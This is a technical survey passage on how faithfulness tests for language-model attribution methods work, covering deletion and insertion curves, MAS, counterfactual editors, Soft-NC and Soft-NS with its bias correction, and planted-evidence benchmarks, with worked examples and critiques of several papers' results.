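The procedure comes from image classification. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, an attribution method that scores pixels by how random masks affect the classifier's output. The paper also introduced the deletion and insertion tests to evaluate the method, and later papers use the name RISE for the tests. The deletion algorithm in the supplementary material sets a fixed number of pixels to zero at each step and records the classifier's output until the image is black.

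Petsiuk and colleagues, like Jacovi and Goldberg after them, objected to testing attributions against human labels. If a classifier recognises a car partly by the road beneath it, an attribution that highlights the road is correct but scores lower when compared with a human-drawn box around the car.

Suppose a prompt has three sentences, and two attribution methods rank them differently:

| Sentences masked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Area |
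|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response, good ranking | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Response, poor ranking | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.67 |

Each step covers a third of the horizontal axis, and the area of each strip is its width times the average of its two heights. The total area is (0.70 + 0.25 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.33 for the good ranking and (0.95 + 0.75 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.67 for the poor ranking.

No fixed area separates good attributions from bad ones, because the curve also depends on the prompt. In the marble problem, the answer needs both numbers, so masking the sentence that contains either one drops the curve almost to 0. The area is about 0.17 for a ranking that puts one of these sentences first and about 0.50 for a ranking that puts the distractor first. Random rankings therefore average about 0.28, which is lower than the good ranking's 0.33 on the other prompt.

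### Insertion

The insertion test starts from the fully masked input and restores sources from highest-scored to lowest. With a good ranking, the response recovers early, so a larger area under the curve is better. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) describes deletion as a measure of necessity and insertion as a measure of sufficiency, the same two ideas behind comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

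The two tests can detect different errors. In the marble problem, suppose one method ranks the sentences 1, 3, 2 and another ranks them 1, 2, 3, putting the distractor, sentence 2, ahead of sentence 3, which the answer needs. Both have a deletion area of 0.17, because the response collapses once sentence 1 is removed. On insertion, the first method recovers the response after two sentences and scores 0.50, while the second needs all three and scores 0.17.

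The reverse happens when two sentences each state the answer and a third is irrelevant. Restoring either useful sentence recovers the response, so a ranking that starts with one of them scores 0.83 on insertion whichever sentence comes second. On deletion, it scores 0.50 if the other useful sentence comes second and 0.83 if the irrelevant one does.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), a paper on image attribution, prefers deletion because the first deletion steps stay close to the real input, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary blank image. It also finds that spread-out maps do better on insertion because they bring in useful secondary details, while sharper maps do better on deletion. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) reports results from both tests for models that take images and text.

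### What MAS adds

The RISE score uses an attribution's scores only to rank the sources. Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, pointed out that adding the same constant to every score therefore leaves the result unchanged, even though it changes how important the sources appear relative to each other. For example, with scores of 4 and 1, the first source appears four times as important as the second. After adding 10 to both, it appears only about 1.3 times as important.

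MAS compares the response curve with a second curve, which for deletion shows how much of the total attribution remains in the prompt. The researcher adds up the absolute values of the scores on unmasked sources and divides by the total for all sources. The score is then:

MAS deletion = area under the response + area under |response − remaining attribution|

Suppose the good ranking above came from scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The remaining attribution is 1 at the start, 0.5 after the first sentence, 0.2 after the second and 0 at the end.

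| Sentences masked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Remaining attribution | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | – |
| Absolute difference | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |

MAS is 0.33 + 0.07 = 0.40. The original method also clips and rescales the penalised curve to lie between 0 and 1, which changes nothing here.

Other scores that rank the sentences in the same order have the same RISE score but a different MAS:

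| Attribution scores | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 1.5, 1.3, 1.2 (the row above plus 1) | 0.33 | 0.475 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

The first row matches the response exactly and has no penalty. The third spreads the attribution too evenly, and the last concentrates it too much. Multiplying every score by ten would not change MAS, which tests only the relative sizes of the scores.

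In one example from Walker, Simon and colleagues, two attribution maps explain why a classifier recognised a warplane. The noisier map had a slightly better RISE insertion score, 0.992 against 0.975. For insertion, MAS subtracts the penalty instead of adding it. The penalty was 0.183 for the noisier map and 0.067 for the cleaner one, so the cleaner map had the better MAS score, 0.908 against 0.809.

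MAS also ranked attribution methods more consistently from image to image than RISE did. On 5,000 ImageNet pictures with a ResNet-101 classifier, the consistency of the rankings of three methods across images was 0.678 for MAS deletion and 0.378 for RISE deletion, where 1 means the same order on every image. This is weaker evidence for MAS than it appears, because the three methods were chosen for their large visual differences, and a metric that penalises noise will tend to put a noisy method last on every image. A metric can also rank methods consistently in the wrong order.

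Another difficulty is that the effect of masking a source depends on what is already masked. In the marble problem, sentences 1 and 3 are equally necessary, so attributions of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 seem fair. But masking sentence 1 alone removes the response, so the deletion version of MAS penalizes any attribution that remains. Lower is better in this version, and the fair attributions score 0.33 while attributions of 1, 0 and 0 score 0.17. In the insertion version, higher is better, and the fair attributions score 0.33 while the concentrated ones score at most 0.17.

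Walker, Jha and Ewetz (2025) met the same conflict in *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers*, where they built attributions to optimise these metrics directly. They chose an order of image patches for insertion and deletion, then set each patch's score to minimise the MAS penalty. One set of scores generally cannot match both response curves, so they fitted the scores to an average of the two. They acknowledge that MAS encourages sparse attributions, which mark the least information the model needs. For a picture of an elephant, the best-scoring attribution marked mainly the tusks. They added a setting that spreads the scores over the rest of the animal, but the attribution then scores worse.

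### Choices that change the numbers

The size of the sources and the number of steps limit how low the area can go. If the response falls to 0 at the first of n equal steps, the area is still 1/(2n). This minimum is 0.17 for three steps, 0.05 for ten and 0.025 for twenty. A sentence-level test on a short prompt therefore has a higher minimum than a token-level test with twenty steps.

Prompt length has a related effect, because the important text takes up a smaller fraction of a longer prompt. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, which introduced the FlashTrace method, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on HotpotQA with contexts of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. At the longer length, the RISE score of information flow routes fell from 0.059 to 0.040, and that of AttnLRP from 0.383 to 0.232. These lower scores do not necessarily mean that the attributions became more faithful.

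The deletion score also depends on which sources can be removed. Yuan and colleagues tested information flow routes on MMStar, a set of questions about images, and found a deletion score of 0.409 when they masked only image patches and 0.222 when they masked image and text together.

The values that replace deleted pixels or tokens can change which attribution method appears better. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion because a classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. They started insertion from a blurred image because sharp edges can create false evidence. For example, an oval patch on a plain background may look like a balloon. Walker, Simon and colleagues changed the deletion replacement from black to random values on ImageNet with ResNet-101. The rank correlation between the methods' scores before and after the change was 0.369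 for RISE and 0.680 for MAS. For language models, the replacement can be end-of-sequence tokens, padding tokens or plausible text, and masked prompts can be unlike anything a model normally reads.

Normalisation can matter even more. Take a response of 100 tokens with a log-probability of −20 given the full prompt, −60 after the first sentence is masked and −120 after everything is masked. The height of the curve after the first step depends on which quantity the researcher rescales:

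| Quantity rescaled to run from 1 to 0 | Height after the first step |
|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.60 |
| Average probability per token (geometric mean) | 0.48 |
| Probability of the whole response | Almost 0 |

Yuan and colleagues use the geometric mean. Pan, Liu and colleagues describe their measure as the joint probability of the whole response. For a long response, this would usually be close to zero even with the full prompt, so they probably rescale their scores in a way they don't describe. The original version of MAS also makes the deletion curve monotonic, so the curve cannot show a rise in probability when a misleading source is deleted.

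Published formulas for the area also differ. For the good ranking above, the strips give 0.33. The formula printed in the 2024 MAS paper divides the sum of all four heights by three, which gives 0.50. Walker, Jha and Ewetz divide the same sum by four, which gives 0.375. The FlashTrace formula leaves out the starting height and divides by three, which gives 0.17. For a curve that runs from 1 to 0 in 20 steps, these versions differ by at most 0.05, which is still enough to matter when methods have similar scores.

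The MAS formula printed in the FlashTrace paper also compares the response with the attribution removed so far, instead of the attribution that remains. This is almost certainly a misprint, because all the MoreHopQA scores in the paper are below 0.5, and the printed formula could not produce a MAS score that low. When the highest attribution scores are removed first, the removed share grows at least as fast as a straight line, which keeps the MAS score under that formula at 0.5 or above.

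RISE and MAS results can also depend on how negative attribution scores are handled. A negative score usually means that a source made the response less probable. Ranking by signed score removes such a source last, while ranking by absolute value may remove it early and raise the curve. MAS counts the absolute value of a negative score in the total attribution, so setting negative scores to zero can change the penalty even if the order stays the same. The choice had little effect in one experiment by Walker and Ewetz, where the RISE score of leave-one-out perturbation with row attribution was 0.241 with negative scores set to zero and 0.246 with them kept.

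The researcher must also decide which part of the response to score. In the worked marble solution, deleting sentence 1 makes the first generated sentence much less probable but hardly affects the last. Sentence 1 therefore appears essential if the test scores the whole response, but almost irrelevant if it scores only the final sentence. Pan, Liu and colleagues score the reasoning and the answer together, although their baseline methods explain only the answer, so those baselines are judged partly on text they were not used to explain.

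Some researchers keep only the examples that the model answered correctly. A deletion test does not require correct answers, since it measures the probability of whatever the model wrote. Pan, Liu and colleagues still filter for their main results because the reasoning behind a wrong answer may add noise. They repeated the HotpotQA test without the filter but with longer contexts, so the results do not isolate the filter's effect.

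### One baseline in two papers

Two papers tested leave-one-out perturbation with Qwen 3 8B on MoreHopQA, a set of questions that take several steps of reasoning. Walker and Ewetz report a RISE score of 0.305. Pan, Liu and colleagues adapted Walker and Ewetz's code for this baseline but report 0.249, which is 18% lower. For comparison, the average improvement reported for CAGE on MoreHopQA and another dataset is 11%.

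The two evaluations differ in several ways:

| Choice | Walker and Ewetz | Pan, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit removed | Sentence | Token |
| Steps | One per sentence | 20, each with 5% of the tokens |
| Replacement | End-of-sequence tokens | A baseline token, such as padding |
| Text scored | The "original output" | Reasoning and answer |
| Examples | 500 | 100 |
| Correct answers only | No filter stated | Yes |
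| Normalisation | Not specified | Not specified |

Some of these differences may be smaller than they look, because certain models use the same token for padding and for the end of a sequence, and the "original output" may include the reasoning. The difference in units is clearer, because a 5% step can end mid-sentence and leave part of the sentence readable, which cannot happen in the sentence-level test.

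Two other baselines appear in both papers, and they show that the gap is not a constant offset:

| Base method | RISE, Walker and Ewetz | RISE, Pan, Liu and colleagues | MAS, Walker and Ewetz | MAS, Pan, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out perturbation | 0.305 | 0.249 | 0.448 | 0.347 |
| ReAGent | 0.307 | 0.265 | 0.435 | 0.368 |
| Context length probing | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.364 | 0.348 |

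Context length probing has the same RISE score in both papers, but its advantage over leave-one-out is 0.056 in the first and zero in the second. A different area formula would have changed all three methods' scores by about the same amount, so it cannot fully explain this discrepancy. No simple formula would convert one paper's scores into the other's.

The choice of examples may matter most. In a separate experiment on 100 inputs, Walker and Ewetz obtained 0.241 for the same baseline, model and dataset that had given 0.305 on 500. This difference of 0.064 within one paper is larger than the difference between the papers. It is also too large to be ordinary sampling error, because the scores had standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.14 across examples, and two independent random samples of these sizes should typically differ by about 0.014. Either the 100 inputs were not selected at random or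 some other setting changed.

The FlashTrace paper's 0.249 is close to that 0.241, and its MAS of 0.347 is close to the 0.360 from the same 100-input experiment. The choice of examples may explain most of the gap, or several differences in procedure may happen to cancel out. Running both procedures on the same responses would distinguish these possibilities, but neither paper includes that test.

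## Tests that keep the altered input natural or equally informative

Deleting evidence from a prompt may make the response less probable because the altered prompt is unlike anything in the model's training data. This is the out-of-distribution objection to deletion tests, which assume that the probability falls because the evidence is gone. If deletion turns "Mara has 12 marbles" into "Mara has marbles", a less probable "19" could reflect the missing 12, the broken sentence, or both.

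Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh argue that the problem is worse for autoregressive models than for masked language models such as RoBERTa. Masked models are trained to fill in gaps, so masked input resembles their training data, whereas autoregressive models are trained to continue intact text. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) add in *From Plausible to Actionable* that unnatural text can trigger unrelated behaviour, such as a refusal.

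Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured the problem on two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned for the task and one instruction-tuned model used off the shelf. The task was SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. They replaced the 10% to 50% of tokens with the highest attribution scores, and counted a text as out of distribution if the model found it less likely than 99% of the original sentences. The off-the-shelf model gave these rates:

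| What replaced the top tokens | Gradient norm | Leave-one-out | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from a Pythia-1.4B editor | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Text from a GPT-J editor | 8.3% | 10.9% | 6.4% |
| Nothing (tokens deleted) | 19.9% | 32.8% | 81.4% |
| A mask token | 94.8% | 93.3% | 98.5% |
| An unknown-word token | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |

The attribution method gradient norm scores a token by the size of its gradient, while KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP that fits a weighted linear model. Deleting the tokens KernelSHAP ranked highest produced strange text four times as often as deleting those gradient norm ranked highest. A method can therefore score well on a deletion test by choosing tokens whose removal breaks the sentence.

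For the fine-tuned model, no rate in the same conditions exceeded 2.3%. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuning makes a model more resilient to corrupted text. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning erodes general linguistic knowledge. Detecting strange text from a model's likelihoods requires that knowledge, so fine-tuning may make such detection less reliable.

Whether tokens are deleted or replaced can reverse a test's result. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples (infill). They counted how often the kept tokens preserved the model's prediction better than random sets of the same size. For attention scores with Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, this win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill.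 For Qwen 2.5, it was about 77% with both. Infill preserves the text's length but not its fluency (one of their examples reads "gorgeous a seductive an"), so a disagreement between the two methods shows that the result depends on the method, but not which figure is right.

Comparison with the random sets also revealed a problem that can't be seen in raw deletion scores. In 18 of 56 deletion results, the attribution beat fewer than half of the random sets. Fourteen of these results came from gradients, often because the method selected function words at the start of the sentence.

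Most of this evidence concerns individual tokens. Deleting a whole sentence usually leaves grammatical text, so the objection probably applies less to sentence-level top-k drops. Walker and Ewetz's sentence-level tests of CAGE use end-of-sequence tokens, which are closer to the mask tokens in the table than to plain deletion.

### Fluent counterfactuals

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's alternative is to rewrite the important tokens so that the text stays fluent but the model's prediction flips. Researchers call such a text a counterfactual. The test has four steps:

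1. The model labels a text, and an attribution method ranks the tokens by how much they favour that label over the runner-up.
2. The researcher masks the top 10% of tokens.
3. A second language model, the editor, receives the masked text and the runner-up label and fills the gaps.
4. If the first model's label does not flip, the researcher masks 20%, then 30%, and stops at 50%.

The score is the average percentage of the text that is masked, and lower is better. Suppose the text is "the plot is dull". If "dull" ranks first, the editor can replace it with "gripping" and flip the label immediately. If "plot" ranks first, the editor has to try to flip the label while "dull" is still in the text.

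Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained three editors on texts with 5% to 50% of the tokens masked, each followed by its label and the original text. With the Pythia-1.4B editor, 200 examples from SST-2 gave these results:

| Attribution method | Masked, fine-tuned | Flipped, fine-tuned | Masked, off the shelf | Flipped, off the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5% | 67.5% | 41.4% | 34.5% |
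| Leave-one-out | 35.5% | 56.5% | 40.8% | 29.5% |
| Gradient × input | 40.5% | 32.0% | 42.9% | 27.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1% | 22.0% | 43.6% | 28.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7% | 18.5% | 44.7% | 23.5% |
| Random | 44.6% | 22.5% | 44.8% | 21.0% |

The simple methods did best on the fine-tuned model, while integrated gradients did no better than random. On the off-the-shelf model, every method scored within about four points of random, and none consistently beat random on AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic.

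A text whose label never flips counts as 50% masked, which narrows the range of scores. For the fine-tuned model, successful flips took about 26% masking on average with both the gradient norm and random scores, so the gap between 33.5% and 44.6% comes almost entirely from how often the editor flipped the label. Some of the published averages do not fit this rule. For the off-the-shelf model on AG-News with the GPT-J editor, integrated gradients averages 38.6% with a flip rate of 12%, but the 88% of texts that never flipped would alone contribute 44 points.

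The main argument for using editors to supply the replacement text is that the resulting rankings of attribution methods are consistent. The fine-tuned model gave similar rankings with every kind of replacement, but the off-the-shelf model's rankings agreed well only when editors supplied the text. This is good evidence that crude replacements distort the rankings. It is weaker evidence that the editors' ranking is right, because all three editors had the same kind of training and may share its biases.

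A counterfactual adds evidence as well as removing it. An editor can flip a label by writing a strongly worded phrase in an unimportant position, which may be why random masking still flipped 22.5% of the labels. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that synthetic text can contain hidden patterns that a model exploits. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge a similar risk, and they tested only classification. A long generated response has no obvious opposite for an editor to produce, so the method does not transfer easily to context attribution.

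Researchers can also train the model on altered text so that such text is no longer unusual input. The validity condition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires this training for tests that mask the input. F-Fidelity, an evaluation method that Basu and Chakraborty compare with their own, fine-tunes an existing model on altered inputs. They point out that the results then describe the fine-tuned model, not the one in use.

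### Plausible replacements and probabilistic attribution

Some attribution methods avoid leaving gaps in the prompt when they compute their scores. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) starts from random scores and repeatedly replaces a random 30% of the tokens with RoBERTa's predictions. If the probability of the token being explained falls by Δ, it adds logit((1 + Δ)/2) to the score of every replaced token and logit((1 − Δ)/2) to the score of every other token. For example, a fall from 0.9 to 0.3 gives Δ = 0.6, so the replaced tokens gain 1.39 and the others lose 1.39.

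The process stops when the explained token stays among the model's top three predictions after RoBERTa's words replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores. Zhao and Shan average three such runs.

The natural replacements made ReAGent faster, but not clearly more faithful. With a 354-million-parameter GPT-2, it needed 244 rounds on average, compared with 4,041 when the replacements were random words from the vocabulary. But the random words gave better results on Zhao and Shan's two metrics for all six models (Soft-NC) and four of the six (Soft-NS).

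*Probabilistic attribution* takes the idea further by averaging over every token that could have stood in a position. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, define the score of a token as

score = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown) ]

The denominator is a weighted average over the vocabulary:

P(response | token unknown) = Σ P(response | prompt with v in the gap) · w(v)

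The weight w(v) is the probability that v belongs in the gap, given the rest of the prompt. A language model only predicts forwards, so the weight is calculated with Bayes' rule. It is proportional to the probability of v given the text before the gap, multiplied by the probability of the text after the gap once v is in place.

Suppose that only three numbers could fill the gap in "Mara has … marbles":

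| Number in the gap | Weight | Probability of "19" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.004 |

The average is 0.104, so the score of "12" is log(0.90/0.104) = 2.16. Broken sentences have little weight in the calculation because the model gives implausible tokens a low probability.

A score near zero can mean either that the response does not depend on the token or that the rest of the prompt implies the token so strongly that hiding it removes no information. A negative score means that the likely alternatives would, on average, have made the response more probable. In one example, Llama-3.2-1B gave a muddled answer to a question about the Cassini space probe, and part of the word "Passage" at the start of the prompt had a negative score. When Shilpika and colleagues replaced "Passage" with "Sentence", to which the model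 assigned a higher probability, the answer became coherent.

The main drawback is the amount of computation it requires. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 50-token prompt requires 5 million altered prompts. Shilpika and colleagues suggest summing over only the likeliest tokens. They tested the method on seven short prompts and eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and found it better than or close to five other methods in most cases. Those comparisons used ordinary tests such as deletion and sufficiency, so probabilistic attribution is a more natural way to compute scores but not yet a way to evaluate other methods. Extending it to sentences would also require averaging over possible sentences, which is far harder than averaging over a vocabulary.

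### Soft-NC and Soft-NS

Another approach weakens tokens according to their scores instead of removing a few completely. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) introduced this for text classifiers, with soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The sufficiency test keeps each number in a token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score and otherwise sets it to zero. The comprehensiveness test uses a probability of one minus the score. A token with a score of 0.8 therefore keeps about 80% of its embedding in the first test and about 20% in the second.

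Zhao and Aletras checked how often each metric rated a real attribution above a random one. Soft comprehensiveness did so 52.9% of the time, compared with 39.4% for the hard version. Soft sufficiency did so 46.2% of the time, compared with 34.9% for the hard version. The soft versions did better, but only soft comprehensiveness exceeded the 50% expected by chance.

Zhao and Shan adapted the metrics to generated text. With a large vocabulary, almost any alteration can drive the probability of one particular token close to zero, so they compare whole next-token distributions using the Hellinger distance:

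H(P, Q) = √( Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ) / √2

This is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The two metrics, known as Soft-NC and Soft-NS, are

Soft-NC = H_removed / H_blank

Soft-NS = max(0, H_blank − H_kept) / H_blank

Each H is the distance between the model's original distribution and its distribution after the input is altered. H_removed comes from weakening the high-scored tokens, H_kept from weakening the low-scored ones, and H_blank from setting the whole input to zero. If H_blank is 0.8, H_removed is 0.4 and H_kept is 0.2, then Soft-NC is 0.5 and Soft-NS is 0.75. Higher is better for both. For long responses, Zhao and Shan compute the metrics at every fifth generated token and average them.

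ReAGent had the best result in 17 of 18 averages over tasks and models in the experiments. Later work has also adopted Soft-NC and Soft-NS. *Noiser* (2025), which introduced another attribution method, uses their sum as its final measure of faithfulness.

### The bias towards high average scores

Huang and Chan, in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that Soft-NC and Soft-NS compare attribution methods unfairly. A token's score sets the probability of keeping it in the sufficiency test and of removing it in the comprehensiveness test, so a method's average score determines how much text is kept on average. A method that gives every token a high score keeps most of the prompt in the first test and removes most of it in the second, which raises its results in both even if its scores don't show which tokens matter.

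On IMDb film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, the uncorrected metrics gave these results:

| Attribution method | Expected words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Saliency (gradients) | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

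Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own attribution method. Value zeroing measures the effect of setting token representations inside the network to zero. Random scores ranked second on Soft-NS, ahead of every established method, because they kept about four times as many words as most of those methods did.

The correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + s_m^α) / m = π

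If the target average is 0.6, a method with scores of 0.81 and 0.09 falls short, with an average of 0.45. With α = 0.5, the scores become 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6. Another method with scores of 0.6 and 0.6 already meets the target, so its α is 1. Both methods now keep the same expected share of the text, so a difference between their results reflects how they distribute that share.

Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random maskings at each, and report the area under the resulting curve. They call the corrected metrics π-Soft-NC and π-Soft-NS.

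Raising the scores to a power preserves their order but changes their ratios. In the example, the first score was nine times the second before the correction and three times after it. For a target average of 0.25, α is about 3.3 and the scores become 0.50 and almost 0. The corrected metrics therefore test a family of rescaled attributions, only one of which has the method's original scores. A score of zero stays at zero under any positive power, so if a method such as ContextCite gives three of four sources a score of zero, the correction cannot raise the average above 0.25.

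The correction does little to make the altered prompts more natural. Huang and Chan keep or blank each token's entire embedding, so every altered prompt is missing whole tokens, and the masking is gradual only on average. They acknowledge that the altered inputs may still differ from natural text.

### How Grad-ELLM and random scores fare

Grad-ELLM combines attention with gradients. At each layer, attention builds an output vector by adding up vectors from earlier tokens. The method multiplies each token's contribution to that vector by the gradient of the predicted token's logit, its raw output value, and sets negative results to zero:

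scoreᵢ = max(0, Σ_c w_c · λᵢ · v_ic)

Here w_c is the gradient for component c of the output vector, v_ic is the same component of token i's vector, and λᵢ is the token's attention weight. Ordinary attention weights tend to concentrate on a few tokens. Grad-ELLM instead rescales the raw similarities behind them to run from 0 to 1, which spreads the scores more widely. It then adds the scores from several layers. On Llama, it takes 0.32 seconds per film review, compared with 45.2 seconds for value zeroing.

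Huang and Chan tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on two sets of film reviews, a set of yes/no questions called BoolQ, a set of questions about short stories, and a set of biographies to continue. The corrected metrics, averaged over the five datasets, were:

| Attribution method | π-Soft-NS, Llama | π-Soft-NC, Llama | π-Soft-NS, Mistral | π-Soft-NC, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |
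| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
| Input × gradient | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Saliency | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.490 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Value zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.761 | 0.419 | 0.502 |
| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |

DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a blank input. Random scores are now clearly last on π-Soft-NS, as they should be, but on π-Soft-NC they still beat attention, value zeroing and ReAGent on Llama, and input × gradient and saliency on Mistral. Random scores also beat three gradient-based methods on π-Soft-NC with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Huang and Chan note that methods beat random scores only when π is above about 0.5.

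The paper's older-style tests separated random scores from real ones better. These tests, reported in the appendix, delete or insert tokens in order of importance on the three classification datasets and measure how often the model's label flips. Random scores ranked last on insertion for both models, last on deletion for Llama, and second to last on deletion for Mistral. Equalising the amount of text removes a known bias, but it doesn't by itself make a metric better at detecting worthless attributions.

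Grad-ELLM's lead on π-Soft-NC is also less secure than it looks. On Llama, the lead comes from BoolQ, where Grad-ELLM scored 2.398 and the other methods scored between 1.557 and 2.228. Averaged over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM scores 0.550 and ranks fourth, behind value zeroing (0.568), attention (0.567) and DeepLIFT (0.552). On Mistral, its lead over DeepLIFT is only 0.003. Huang and Chan also chose Grad-ELLM's number of layers for each model and dataset using results on these same metrics, but ran most of the other methods with default settings.

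ReAGent's poor results are hard to interpret for a similar reason. To save computation, Huang and Chan allowed it 32 rounds and two runs, whereas Zhao and Shan allowed it up to 3,000 rounds in each of three runs.

### Letting attention change or holding it fixed

When a token disappears, the model also redistributes its attention over the remaining tokens. If "12" is missing from the marble problem, the model may attend more to the shop's opening hour. The results above include such shifts because the model recomputes its attention weights for every altered prompt. Huang and Chan call this recomputation dynamic routing. Their alternative, fixed routing, reuses the attention weights from the original prompt, so that mainly the content carried by the masked tokens changes.

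With fixed routing on Llama, Grad-ELLM falls from first to seventh of nine on π-Soft-NC, with an average of 0.500, and value zeroing leads with 0.532. Grad-ELLM's score on BoolQ drops from 2.398 to 0.675. A value above 1 means that masking part of the prompt changed the output more than blanking all of it, which is hard to explain as a loss of evidence. Values above 1 disappear on BoolQ when attention is fixed, so they probably reflect how the model redirects its attention in an unusual prompt.

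On Mistral, Grad-ELLM stays first on π-Soft-NC with 0.664, but random scores, at 0.602, are close to most of the other methods. One dataset again has a large effect. On SST-2, ReAGent reached 1.262 and random scores reached 1.031, while attention, DeepLIFT and value zeroing were all below 0.75. On π-Soft-NS, random scores are last for both models under both fixed and dynamic routing.

Dynamic routing fits the behavioural standard of faithfulness because it measures what the model does with the altered prompt. Fixed routing is closer to the internal standard because it isolates one part of the computation. But it has its own out-of-distribution problem, because it combines attention weights from one prompt with token content from another, a combination the network would not normally produce.

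## Tests against evidence known to matter

If researchers already know which parts of a prompt matter, they can use them to test an attribution. They mark the relevant evidence, or plant it in the prompt, then let the model respond and check whether the attribution gives that evidence high scores. Because the metric doesn't require masking or deleting text, the out-of-distribution objection does not apply to it, although it can still apply to the attribution method. The result depends on the assumption that the model relied on the marked or planted evidence.

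### Attribution coverage

Walker and Ewetz built a test of this kind from two collections of arithmetic word problems, keeping the 1,258 problems with at least three sentences. They inserted distractor sentences among the original ones, let the model write out a solution, and explained the final sentence of that solution. They count every original sentence as relevant. Attribution coverage is the share of relevant sentences whose attribution lies near an equal share:

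coverage = (number of relevant sentences with 0.5/G ≤ r ≤ 1.5/G) / G

Here G is the number of relevant sentences, and r is a sentence's score divided by the sum of all scores in the prompt, including those of distractors. With four relevant sentences, the equal share is 0.25 and the accepted band runs from 0.125 to 0.375.

| Shares of the four relevant sentences | Share of the distractors | Coverage |
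|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.15 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.125, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the second row, the first sentence's share is too large to fall within the band, so the attribution scores 0.75 even if the model relied most on that sentence. The third row has no attribution on distractors but scores 0, while the last row has perfect coverage with half its attribution on distractors.

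The last row also describes an uninformative attribution that gives every sentence the same score. If the prompt has four distractors, each of the eight sentences gets a share of 0.125, which is just inside the band. Equal scores have perfect coverage whenever the distractors do not outnumber the relevant sentences. In Walker and Ewetz's illustrated example, relevant sentences and distractors alternate, so equal scores would have a coverage of 1, whereas the highest average in their results is 0.635. Coverage can therefore rise because the scores are spread more evenly, even if the attribution is no better at finding the right sentences.

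The labels also have flaws. They count every original sentence as relevant, even if the answer does not need it. The distractor that Walker and Ewetz quote, "Unrelated sentence.", has no number that might mislead the model, so it is easier to ignore than the shop's opening hour in the marble problem. Walker and Ewetz also do not mention removing problems that the model answered wrongly. If a model answered wrongly because it ignored a relevant sentence, a faithful attribution would give that sentence a low score, which would lower the attribution's coverage.

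### Planted evidence and the recovery rate

Pan, Liu and colleagues tested FlashTrace on three kinds of task from RULER, a benchmark for long prompts:

| Task | What the prompt contains | Labelled evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Needle in a haystack | Essays with inserted sentences that each give a "special magic number" for some key | The inserted sentences |
| Variable tracking | Assignments such as X1 = 5, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2, scattered through filler text | Every assignment in the target chain |
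| HotpotQA | A question, the paragraphs needed to answer it, and distractor paragraphs | The paragraphs that support the answer |

The needle tasks require two, four or eight numbers. The variable-tracking chains have between two and ten assignments, and one version contains three parallel chains.

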